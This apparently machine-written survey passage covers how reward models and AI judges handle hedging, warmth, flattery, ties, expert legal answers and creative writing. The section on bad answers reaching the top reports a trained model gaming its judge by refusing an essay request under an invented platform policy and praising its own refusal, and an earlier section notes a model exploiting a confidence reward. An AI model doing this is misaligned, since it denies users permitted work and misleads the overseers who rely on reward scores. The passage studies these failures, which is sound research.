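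Five reward models scored answers to knowledge and reasoning questions with and without an added expression of doubt. All five gave a wrong answer a higher score without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 per cent.

A judge could learn this bias from pairs of right and wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged in 24.7 per cent of their wrong answers and 11.1 per cent of their correct ones. If the two answers in each pair were hedged independently at these rates, the wrong answer would be the hedged one in about 72 per cent of pairs where only one was hedged, so penalising hedges would help a judge pick the right answer. Each pair has only one wrong answer, so the judge cannot learn from these pairs that a hedged mistake is better than a confident one. A confident tone is also poor evidence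 of accuracy, since three-quarters of the wrong answers in that study contained no hedge.

The bias varies a lot between judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges a reference answer and asked whether another answer was correct. When GPT-4o added expressions of doubt to correct answers, the share that Llama-3-8B accepted fell from 95.0 to 47.8 per cent, while the share that the 70-billion-parameter version accepted fell only from 94.8 to 91.8 per cent. Human judges based their verdicts on whether the answer was correct.

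AI judges may also be biased towards hedging. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined pairs of answers about images that GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, had rated. When the two answers were similar in length, the preferred ones contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions as the rejected ones. Much of that gap came from "suggest" and "suggesting", which may be more common in answers that interpret the picture more, so the figure does not establish that GPT-4V favoured hedging itself.

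A fixed correction will therefore not suit every judge. Fein and colleagues tried removing the part of each reward model's internal activity that was associated with a preference for high, medium or low stated confidence. They then measured the correlation between the confidence label each model preferred and whether the answer was correct. For one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at the standard correction strength but fell to 0.01 at one and a half times that strength. For another, it dropped from 0.35 to 0.13 at the standard strength.

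Uncertainty has an advantage over other kinds of caution, because developers can measure how much doubt is appropriate when questions have known answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling an earlier version of its model 16 times per question at each of six levels of reasoning effort. The developers used the model's abstentions as examples where it otherwise gave only wrong answers, and its answers as examples where it otherwise only abstained. They could therefore use the model's own results to decide whether it should answer, without needing a person to compare two replies.

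Beam's developers used a reward with five levels, from confident and correct down to plainly incorrect, and a judge inferred confidence from an answer's wording. The model learned to exploit this, so they dropped the scheme and began treating hedged answers as abstentions. Judging the warnings in an answer about a headache is even harder, because there is no answer key for how many a reader needs.

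### Warmth and bluntness

Nearly every reader would find a joke in reply to news of a death wrong in tone, so a developer can safely label it as worse. Readers would disagree far more about whether a reply to a nervous job applicant should start with reassurance or go straight to the weak paragraph in the cover letter.

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates whether a judge can detect a trait from how much that trait affects its overall verdict. The study had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of answers, once for overall quality and again for each of 87 traits. For traits, it counted only verdicts that stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped.

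The first column of figures shows how often picking the answer with more of a trait matched the existing label, which came from people, AI models or benchmarks. The second shows how often judges that chose different overall winners agreed on which answer had more of the trait. Random choice would give about 50 per cent in either column.

| Trait | Matches the label | Agreement on which answer has more |
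|---|---|---|
| Calibration of confidence | 75.2% | 62.6% |
| Respectfulness | 73.4% | 72.4% |
| Empathy | 66.7% | 89.6% |
| Warmth | 66.1% | 89.5% |
| Directness | 59.6% | 83.7% |
| Cautious framing | 57.5% | 83.8% |
| Hedging | 54.3% | 92.7% |
| Sycophancy | 51.8% | 86.6% |
| Tendency to refuse | 48.9% | 90.6% |

Judges usually agree on which answer hedges more, but agree much less on which is better calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches what its writer knows. The amount of hedging predicts the label poorly, but calibration predicts it well. This fits the headache example, where the number of warnings is obvious but the right number depends on the request. A score near 50 per cent could also mean that the trait didn't affect the choices of the people or models who supplied the labels.

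The figures for warmth and empathy don't establish that a warmer answer is better. Warm answers may also tend to be more complete, and judges gave a consistent verdict on warmth for only about a third of pairs and on empathy for about 15 per cent. Across all traits, judges that picked different winners agreed 85.9 per cent of the time with the consistency filter, but only 69.5 per cent without it.

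Cao and colleagues also asked seven people about 23 pairs, nearly all chosen because models disagreed on them. One request was to complete a rhyme. The first reply opened with a disclaimer about not recognising the rhyme, then gave a version and repeated the reservations. The second gave only two lines. All seven found the first more hedged and the second more direct, but two preferred the first and five the second.

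In another pair, both replies offered lessons from academic life. One was a blunt sentence about not working harder than the student, and the other was a longer reflection on learning from hardship. All seven people found the longer reply warmer, but five preferred it, one preferred the blunt reply and one gave no verdict. People can therefore agree about the tone of two replies and still prefer different ones, whereas a label assigned by construction would have treated one of those preferences as wrong. The sample is tiny and deliberately chosen, so it cannot show how common such splits are.

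### Flattery

Flattery is a useful test because a developer can add it to an answer without changing most of the content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 questions that expressed an opinion, including one about whether modern art is lazy. GPT-4o produced two versions of each answer, one more flattering than the other. Three people compared each pair, and the majority's choice counted as the preferred answer.

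People chose the flattering version about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted to act as judges, chose it about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Four reward models chose it slightly less often than people did.

The team then fine-tuned the reward models on constructed pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer was flattering and had GPT-4o add flattery to the rejected one, so the flattering answer was always the rejected one. The trained models chose flattery less often, but their disagreement with people rose from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the models had favoured flattery less than people did even before the training.

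The same method reduced disagreement over vagueness by 22.8 percentage points. The reward models had favoured vague answers far more than people did, so pushing them in one direction helped. For flattery, the method increased disagreement by 3.8 points. That rise is small, was measured on only 100 questions and could partly be noise, but it fits what the headache example suggests will happen when pairs always penalise the same side. It also resembles the overshoot in the bold-section experiment.

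Flattery is different from agreeing with a false statement, although developers often call both sycophancy. Fein and colleagues tested agreement by adding a suggested answer to the user's question. They used only questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, so any switch to the user's wrong answer was clearly a mistake.

The five reward models favoured the user's wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. An attempt to remove this tendency from the models' internal activity also made them less likely to favour the user's answer when it was right, or had other drawbacks. Constructed pairs could help because the developer knows which answer is false. The set would also need pairs in which the user is right and the answer that disagrees is marked as worse, so that the judge doesn't learn to penalise agreement itself.

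### Whether the seed model already knows

A defender of constructed pairs can reply that the pairs don't need to teach tone or caution, because the seed model may already be able to assess both well from its earlier training on human preferences. Training on the pairs would then only need to preserve that ability.

There is some evidence for this. Judges with very different overall preferences still recognise warmth, hedging and refusals in much the same way. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on the 87 traits and changed only how much each trait counted, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.5 to 72.0 per cent, and all 21 judges improved. The judges had evidently detected traits that they weren't weighting well. The larger Llama judge's resistance to hedging also suggests that some biases shrink as seed models improve.

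But a judge that can detect warmth may still give it the wrong weight. The three prompted judges that favoured flattery were general models that had already gone through preference training, much like a seed model. Priorities also vary between models. In Cao and colleagues' analysis, Google's Gemma-3-27B gave empathy more weight than correctness, while the newer Gemma-4-31B gave following instructions the most weight. A developer who relies on the seed model to judge tone therefore adopts that model's priorities, probably without having measured them.

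A direct test would compare the seed model and the trained judge on the same human-labelled pairs. The answers in each pair should be equally accurate but differ in tone or caution, with the worse answer showing too much of that quality in some pairs and too little in others. The reply would gain support if the seed model agreed with people about as often as people agree with one another and the trained judge did no worse. The test should also include pairs in which the answer with the better tone is slightly less relevant, because training on relevance is most likely to reduce the influence of tone in those pairs.

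Bharadwaj and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this, since it compares models' judgments with people's before and after training on constructed pairs. After training, the models agreed with people slightly less about flattery, but those pairs were about flattery. Altering requests mostly leaves tone unchanged, so it may do less direct harm. Only a similar before-and-after comparison would show how much of the seed model's judgment remains after training.

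## Subtle helpfulness and the choice between two good answers

A developer who labels a pair without reading it needs the two answers to be far apart in quality. Suppose the quality of answers from each of two sources is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one source is 2 points better on average. If the two answers in a pair are independent, the better source writes the better answer in 92 per cent of pairs. If it is only 0.2 points better, the figure drops to 56 per cent, which is not much better than chance.

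Filtering widens the gap further. Filters like those used for the Self-Taught Evaluator and FinRegQA-EU remove wrong labels, but they remove close calls too.

Strong models can already judge many of the pairs that remain. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, took answers that OpenAI's o3 had written to difficult requests and had Gemini 3 Flash damage each one with a minimal change. The change swapped cause and effect, deleted a crucial detail, replaced a key name or reversed a logical condition. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the original in 96.6 to 99.4 per cent of cases, depending on the type of damage, so a judge like it has little left to learn from such pairs.

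### Close calls and ties

A judge comparing two strong answers to the same request has to pick the slightly better one or, if neither is better, recognise a tie. For example, two replies might explain the same four steps for resetting a router in different words, and any winner would be arbitrary.

A judge trained on constructed pairs gets no practice in recognising ties, because every pair is labelled with a winner. Some pairs are in fact ties, such as the two calculations of 35 per cent that differed in one term, and training on them teaches the judge to pick a winner anyway.

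Clear pairs can also make a judge overconfident about close ones. In the earlier example of a reward model with two weights, training raised the weight for answering the question from 0.5 to 4. For two answers with the same tone that differ by only 0.1 marks on answering the question, this raises the probability that the model prefers the better one from 0.51 to 0.60. No training pair showed that such a small difference should count for more than it did before training.

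Labelled ties would counteract this. For a tie, the penalty becomes −½ log P − ½ log(1 − P), which is lowest when P is one half. The update to each weight is then

change in w = η × (½ − P) × d

This lowers the weight whenever the model favours the answer with the higher mark. For a forced winner, the factor is 1 − P, which is never negative, so clear pairs keep raising the weight.

A judge that must pick a winner can still be used to detect ties. *Open Rubric System* runs each comparison in both orders and records a tie if the verdicts differ. This detects pairs where the order decided the verdict, but it misses ties when the judge consistently picks the longer of two equally good answers. It also records a false tie when the judge gives inconsistent verdicts on a pair with a clear winner.

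Common scoring rules discourage judges from declaring ties. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), a study of judges that work from written criteria, counts ties as errors in its main accuracy score, although it also reports accuracy on only the pairs the judge decided. Suppose a judge can reliably pick the better answer in 60 of 100 pairs but can't distinguish the answers in the other 40. It scores 60 if it declares those 40 ties and about 80 if it guesses.

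### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 directly tests whether a model treats equally good answers alike. Malik and colleagues wrote its 102 questions by hand, with some help from AI models. One is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and unlimited wrong ones.

The score combines two conditions. Every right answer must score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5 points, "violet" 4 and "brown" 1. The right answers are 1 point apart and the wrong one is 3 points below the lower of them, so the model meets both conditions. If "violet" gets only 2 points, the order is still correct, but the right answers are now 3 points apart and "brown" is only 1 point below "violet", so the model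 fails the second condition.

Malik and colleagues explain the second condition by its effect on training. If a model were trained on the second set of scores, switching from "violet" to "red" would raise its score more than switching from "brown" to "violet", so it would mostly learn to give one favourite answer.

Among the 21 leading models listed, scores on Ties range from 67.2 to 90.6. The small reward model that scored 96.6 on Focus, where the losing answers respond to altered requests, scored only 67.4 on Ties. A judge based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored a similar 97.0 on Focus but 90.6 on Ties. Skill at rejecting answers to the wrong request is therefore a poor predictor of how a model treats equally good answers.

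These ties are easy to define because red and violet are obviously equally correct. The subset doesn't test whether a judge recognises a tie between answers with different strengths, such as two equally good letters of condolence, one of which is warmer while the other recalls the dead person more vividly.

### Judging stronger models' answers

Obvious faults become rarer as models improve, so a judge trained on older models' answers may face harder choices later. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this with olympiad-style mathematics problems in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. The weaker models solved 17 to 26 per cent of the problems at the first attempt, and the stronger ones 42 to 50 per cent.

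Each pair contained one correct and one incorrect solution from the same model, so a judge could not use differences in style between models. GPT-4o wrote the example judgments for training. The table gives results for judges that learned both to imitate correct judgments and to prefer them to incorrect ones. A verdict counts only if the judge is right with the two solutions shown in both orders, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. None of the test questions appeared in training.

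| Judge's starting model | Untrained: weaker / stronger models' answers | Trained on weaker models: weaker / stronger models' answers | Trained on stronger models: stronger models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.8 / 27.8 | 58.5 / 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 33.8 / 29.1 | 56.7 / 53.3 | 60.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 40.8 / 38.0 | 71.4 / 65.2 | 71.1 |

All three judges trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers. Singh and colleagues conclude that such judges struggle with newer models and need retraining. But the judges also did worse on the stronger models' answers before training, by 2.7 to 4.7 points, so part of the drop reflects harder pairs. The drop was about the same before and after training for the two smaller judges, and clearly grew only for the largest, from 2.7 to 6.2 points.

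The results are fairly encouraging for anyone with only old answers to train on. When judging stronger models' answers, a judge trained on weaker models' answers improved 76 to 87 per cent as much as one trained on stronger models' answers. Retraining added another 4.0 to 7.6 points.

Every pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. Singh and colleagues dropped a question for any model whose 20 sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect. So the judges never had to choose between two correct solutions, such as one that explained the difficult step and one that skipped it.

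### The unstated need, the useful omission and the right question

Good answers often differ in whether they meet an *unstated need* by giving help the user did not ask for. Suppose a user asks a model to scale a cake recipe from four people to twelve. One reply correctly multiplies every ingredient by three. Another does the same and adds that the mixture won't fit in the original tin and that a deeper cake needs longer in the oven.

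Changing the request to "eight people" would give a rejected answer with the wrong quantities, whether or not either answer mentioned the tin. A developer could build a pair about the tin by deleting the sentence that mentions it from the better reply, but only if the generator had included that sentence.

A good reply also leaves out details the user doesn't need. The cake recipe could include egg substitutes, advice for baking at high altitude and a history of sponge cake, but most users would be better off without these, even if they might all be true. When a pair is made by deleting a crucial detail, as in the experiment with o3's answers, the shorter version is always the worse one. These pairs fit the rule "more detail is better", so they have the same flaw as pairs made by stripping warnings. To correct it, someone would have to decide which details a particular user can do without.

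Clarifying questions are even harder to label in advance. Suppose a user tells an assistant on a Wednesday, "Move my dentist appointment to next Friday." That could mean in two days or in nine. Asking takes a moment, but a wrong guess could mean a missed appointment. Say a correct guess is worth 1, a wrong guess 0 and a question 1 − c, where c is the penalty for interrupting the user. If the most likely reading has probability p, the assistant should ask whenever p is below 1 − c. With c at 0.1, it should ask if it is 60 per cent sure and go ahead if it is 95 per cent sure.

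A judge trained on response pairs that always label asking a question as better would learn to favour assistants that keep interrupting, while one trained on the opposite labels would learn to favour careless guesses.

### What users' corrections reveal

Users often state such needs only in their next message, when they complain about the first answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether a judge can recognise the improvement a complaint leads to. They asked Gemini 3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3-8B to improve the damaged o3 answers, once without feedback and once with simulated user feedback that explained how to fix the fault. They also ran the test on real conversations in which users had criticised an answer.

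With feedback, Gemini 3 Flash repaired 95.6 per cent of the damaged answers, compared with 86.3 per cent without it. The team then selected the cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the fault, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare the two versions.

| Origin of the fault | Model that revised the answer | Cases | Judge preferred the repaired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted on purpose | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
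| Inserted on purpose | Qwen3-8B | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real conversation | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34% |
| Real conversation | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54% |

The judge had caught more than 96 per cent of the inserted errors when the answers differed in no other way. Here, both versions had been fully revised, so the error was one difference among many. The first row also includes only errors that Gemini 3 Flash had failed to fix on its own, which makes them unusually hard. The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a failure, so its score of 54.6 per cent is further above chance than a comparison with 50 per cent suggests.

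Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that a model judges answers badly when it cannot improve them without help. They tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions. Gemini preferred the repaired version in 87.7 per cent of cases where it had fixed the same fault without feedback, and in 72.2 per cent of cases where it had needed feedback. The gap could arise because some faults are harder both to fix and to judge. Either way, the result is a problem for training without human labels, because the generator and the seed model may overlook the same need.

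The figures from real conversations are much weaker evidence because another model decided whether a revision had fixed the problem, and that model agreed only weakly with human annotators (0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). When the judge disagreed with that model, the judge may have been right.

The team also removed feedback that would not apply to every user. In their example, somebody asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. Removing such feedback was sensible for their purpose, but it excludes many of the unstated needs that a human assistant would learn by knowing the person.

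### Expert legal work

Experts also disagree about fine differences. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to assess answers to 30 tasks from commercial practice, such as rewriting an indemnity clause to favour the client. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers, under instructions that set six qualities, including precision, completeness and nuance, to "intermediate", "good" or "excellent". The labels therefore come from how the answers were made, as in a judge's training pairs, and the study is a rare chance to compare such labels with expert opinion.

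The team wanted pairs that were hard to judge. It rejected some other ways of varying quality, such as using models of different sizes, as too easy because a judge could tell the resulting levels apart up to 90 per cent of the time.

In 1,530 comparisons, the lawyers preferred the answer with the higher label 66.9 per cent of the time. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.4 did so 59.9 per cent of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 82.0 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 89.0 per cent. The label records only what the prompt asked for, so agreeing with it more often does not show that Claude Opus 4.8 judges legal work better than lawyers do. The answer with the higher label was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of the lawyers' comparisons, so a rule that always picked the longer answer would have agreed with the label more often than the lawyers or any of the AI judges.

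Length also mattered to the lawyers. Twelve of them judged 300 pairs again after the team replaced the lower-level answer with a new one longer than the "excellent" answer. Their preference for the "excellent" answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent. A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, so this isn't necessarily a bias. But a developer who trained a judge on these pairs could not tell whether it had learned to value nuance or length.

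The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience agreed with the labels least, at 55.7 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent for those with four to seven years. Seven people are too few to support a conclusion, but the same pattern in a larger group would raise doubts about constructed labels.

The 66.9 per cent is hard to interpret because the lawyers could not declare a tie. They would have reached that figure by clearly seeing the intended difference in 34 per cent of pairs and guessing on the rest, or by mildly preferring the higher level in every pair. Pooling verdicts makes a small average difference easier to detect. When all verdicts on a task were combined, the lawyers ranked "excellent" above "good" in 83 per cent of tasks and GPT-5.4 did so in 57 per cent.

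*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that the prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they treat. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they also generated answers that were strong in some qualities and weak in others. GPT-5.4 picked the answer with the higher average level in 58 per cent of 1,500 such pairs. No lawyers judged those pairs, so it is unclear how experts would weigh a precise but incomplete brief against a thorough but vague one.

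### Why errors among the best answers matter in training

A judge does little harm if it picks the slightly worse of two good answers for one user. Training a model against the judge is riskier, because the model moves towards whatever the judge ranks highest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) work out in *Chasing the Tail* how much errors at different points in the ranking matter.

When training raises the score r of a model's answers while keeping the model close to its starting point, the ideal result multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller value of the constant β allows the model to change more.

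Their theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the true quality of the starting model's answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that an answer at 0.9 is better than 90 per cent of the others. The second is that the judge's scores have the same even spread. The judge may put answers in the wrong order, but it uses the whole scale equally. The average true quality after training is then

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β (e^(1/β) − 1)]

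where q(u) is the true quality of the answers that the judge scores at u. The model's distance from its starting point (its KL divergence) is the same whatever the judge's errors.

At β = 0.2, an answer with score u has the weight e^(5u). The shares of the total weight are

top tenth: (e^5 − e^4.5) / (e^5 − 1) = 58.4 / 147.4 = 40%

bottom half: (e^2.5 − 1) / (e^5 − 1) = 11.2 / 147.4 = 7.6%

The formula also gives the cost of particular mistakes. Before training, average quality is 0.5.

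| How the judge orders the answers | Average true quality after training, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Correctly | 0.81 |
| Bottom half in reverse order | 0.79 |
| Top half in reverse order | 0.63 |
| Top tenth in reverse order | 0.80 |
| Top tenth and bottom tenth exchanged | 0.45 |

Reversing the top half does about twelve times as much damage as reversing the bottom half. This supports Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy about the best answers matters most in a judge used for training. Constructed pairs instead mostly train the judge to tell decent answers from poor ones.

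The fourth row is less alarming. Reversing the order of the top tenth barely lowers quality at this β, because even the worst answer in that group is better than the other 90 per cent. With a much smaller β, the model converges on the answer the judge ranks highest, and quality ends near 0.9 when it could have approached 1.

In the last row, training makes the model worse. The answers that the judge ranks highest get the large weights, even if they are terrible. Keeping bad answers out of the top ranks is therefore at least as important as ordering the good ones, and constructed pairs can help with that if they contain the right kinds of bad answer.

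The theorem also assumes that answers of equal true quality get equal scores. Real judges violate this assumption when they favour the longer of two equally good answers, so the formula does not cover the confounders that constructed pairs can introduce.

### Criteria from good pairs and great pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether comparing better answers produces a better training signal. GPT-4.1 wrote a list of criteria for each request, then revised it after seeing a pair of answers. "Good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. A smaller model checked new answers against the criteria, and the researchers used the resulting scores to train Qwen3-8B-Base. The table gives the percentage of comparisons the trained model won against Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's own fully trained version.

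| Basis for the criteria | General requests | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request only | 31.3 | 21.7 | 37.2 |
| One good pair | 33.5 | 22.4 | 39.1 |
| One great pair | 36.8 | 26.5 | 42.2 |
| Four great pairs | 38.7 | 31.4 | 48.9 |

Great pairs helped more than good ones in all three areas. However, GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged these comparisons, and no people took part. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both tasks so that differences between two models' preferences could not affect the result, but some of the gain may therefore reflect a closer match to GPT-4.1's preferences. Scores also rose on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria from experts, from 0.291 with one good pair to 0.316 with one great pair.

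This method struggles to choose between two strong answers largely because their scores tie. In one example, two answers diagnosed the same dangerous blood clot behind the eyes, and both scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 then added a criterion about urgent scans, among other changes, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. Across 1,000 requests, the first version of the criteria predicted GPT-4.1's choice between two strong answers 40.3 per cent of the time, with ties counted as errors. After the criteria were revised using four pairs of great answers, this rose to 49.2 per cent. For weaker answers, it rose only from 66.2 to 68.9 per cent.

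The new criteria rarely dealt with style. In the health experiments, only 0.5 per cent of the changes concerned tone or the quality of communication. The team's own set of general requests also excluded creative writing and any question with several equally good answers, so it cannot test whether a judge recognises a true tie.

Pairs of great answers did not help an ordinary reward model in the same way. When the team trained one on health answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting model won 22.4 per cent of its comparisons, compared with 26.8 per cent when the model in training wrote the pairs. GPT-4.1 labelled both sets. Collecting closer and better pairs may therefore not be enough if they come from a model that writes differently from the one being trained.

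### When a bad answer reaches the top

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes a judge that ranked terrible answers highest. The study used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, as the standard of quality, with no human labels at any stage. It trained smaller Qwen3 judges on that model's scores, then used those judges to provide the rewards for training other models.

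The judges performed similarly on an ordinary test of agreement with gpt-oss-120b, where 100 is perfect. A judge with 14 billion parameters that gave scores without reasoning reached 87.8, and a judge with 8 billion parameters that reasoned first reached 89.3. But the results differed greatly when the judges were used to train other models. Models trained against the judges without reasoning earned nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Models trained against the reasoning judges also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b.

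One of these successful models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped helping its users. Asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits for success, it refused and said that platform policy forbade such writing. It then added text suggesting that the reply had ended, praised its refusal as correct and wrote out an invented policy against the request. The team read 100 of its replies and found the same strategy throughout. gpt-oss-120b still gave these replies high scores after its instructions were rewritten to guard against the trick.

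The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard, a widely used test that compares models' answers with those of a fixed baseline model. The Llama model scored 89.6 per cent on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 per cent. Another version, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, learned a similar trick and scored 90.8 per cent on creative writing and 86.2 per cent on difficult requests.

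These judges were trained on another model's scores, not on constructed pairs, and models based on Qwen did not exploit them as much. Still, the usual constructed pairs would probably offer no better protection. Their rejected answers come from models that attempt some version of the request or insert an ordinary mistake. None of the recipes described so far would produce a refusal with its own favourable review, so a judge trained on those pairs would have no example of such a refusal being rejected.

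## Literary quality and preferences that differ between people

A developer can make a story worse by giving its hero two different names, and any careful reader will notice. Most choices between stories are harder, because both stories may be free of mistakes and the better one may only have a livelier voice or a less predictable ending.

Trained readers partly agree about literary quality. *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which experts answered set questions about the creativity of short stories. Their agreement was 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranging from 0.27 to 0.66 by question. The verdicts of three early models, including GPT-4, were almost unrelated to the experts'. Because experts partly agree, a judge has something to learn about literary quality, but even one that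 learned it perfectly would often disagree with individual experts.

### A writing test with the errors taken out

WritingPreferenceBench tests whether judges can recognise good writing when neither text contains obvious errors. Its 1,800 pairs, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, range from poems and fiction to advertisements and apology letters. Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark in *Beyond Correctness*, first released in October 2025 and revised in January 2026.

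Twenty models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed about 15 per cent of them because they contained serious grammatical errors, made false statements or ignored the request. Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant good enough to publish. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

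The English winners averaged 2.9 and the losers 1.6, so these were not especially close calls. Even so, four reward models that give only a score picked the winner 52.7 per cent of the time on average, and 14 general models prompted to act as judges averaged 53.9 per cent. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, a small judge that reasons before giving its verdict, reached 81.8 per cent in English. Ying and colleagues take this as a sign that judging creative work may require written reasoning.

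| Model | How it judges | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Score only | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Score only | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Score only | 53.1 | 52.0 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Score only | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Trained to reason first | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Trained to reason first | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Trained to reason first | 81.8 | 73.3 |
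| Doubao-1.5-Pro | Prompted | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| OpenAI o3 | Prompted | 48.1 | 42.0 |

The averages near 50 hide real differences between models. On 1,200 pairs, a model that guessed would rarely score more than three points from 50, so RM-Mistral's 62.6 is well above chance. It writes no reasoning, yet in English it did as well as a reasoning judge twice its size. o3's 42.0 in Chinese is about four standard errors below chance. Unless unreadable verdicts counted as errors, o3 was responding to something in the writing and tended to choose against the annotators' preferences.

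The 81.8 per cent score is hard to believe. The other two RM-R1 judges scored between 50.3 and 62.6. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the model that scored 81.8 only 59.8 on what appear to be the same English pairs. Its figure for the smaller DeepSeek version, 57.4, is close to the original 56.8, so a general difference in set-up probably doesn't explain the gap. In the comparison of preference tests described earlier, RM-R1-7B matched only 57.1 per cent of people's votes.

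The published results also contain at least one probable copying error. AceMath-7B, a small reward model for mathematics, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a general one almost four times its size, have identical English scores in seven of eight genres and differ by one point in the eighth. The 81.8 per cent model's English scriptwriting score of 85.9 per cent is also odd, because it does not match a whole number of correct verdicts out of 23, as nearly all the other scores in that genre do.

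Some judges may have done better simply by favoring longer texts. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the English winners averaged 1,450 words and the losers 840. The medians were closer, at 962 and 792, so a minority of very long winners accounts for much of the gap. The winners' lengths also varied three times as much, which they attribute to the variety of good writing.

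### The training data of the highest-scoring judge

Even if the 81.8 per cent figure were right, it would be weak evidence about judges that learn only from constructed pairs. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists about 72,000 training pairs, most of them from a collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues assembled for their own reward models (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024).

| Source | Pairs | Basis of the label |
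|---|---|---|
| Magpie, with answers from Llama models | 31,712 | Another reward model's scores |
| Mathematics | 10,000 | Preferences between solution steps |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | Specific errors in otherwise polished answers, with GPT-4 as the annotator |
| Code | 8,000 | Deliberately introduced bugs |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Human ratings |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | A rule that harmful requests deserve refusal and harmless ones an answer |

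About a tenth of the pairs have human ratings of general quality, and almost a quarter contain planted errors or bugs. Creative writing is rare. Liu and colleagues counted 794 creative writing pairs among the 59,539 they selected from Magpie, and Chen and colleagues then dropped a large part of that selection. In the dropped part, every rejected answer contained a stray formatting marker that the chosen answers lacked, so a judge could have identified the winner from the marker alone.

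Chen and colleagues also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out reasoning for almost 9,000 pairs. About a quarter of its verdicts disagreed with the labels, mostly on harder chat requests, so OpenAI's o3 was given the correct verdicts and rewrote the reasoning for those pairs. RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B was trained on this reasoning before reinforcement learning, while the DeepSeek versions skipped this step, which could explain why they did worse. But o3 scored 48.1 on the English writing pairs and a later Claude model scored 61.0, so it would be strange if training on their reasoning had brought RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B to 81.8.

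Another judge, RRM-7B, also writes out its reasoning and was trained on similar data, but it scored only 44.7 per cent in the comparison where RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.8. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a training mixture that gives the Skywork collection five times the weight of each of the two other sources. It also describes pairs of correct and incorrect answers, but the 7-billion-parameter version was trained without them.

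### Stories that readers voted for

Prompted judges come closer to trained ones when people wrote the stories and cast the votes. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from a Reddit forum where members write fiction from a shared prompt and vote for what they like. The test set has 2,480 comparisons and the training set has 43,827.

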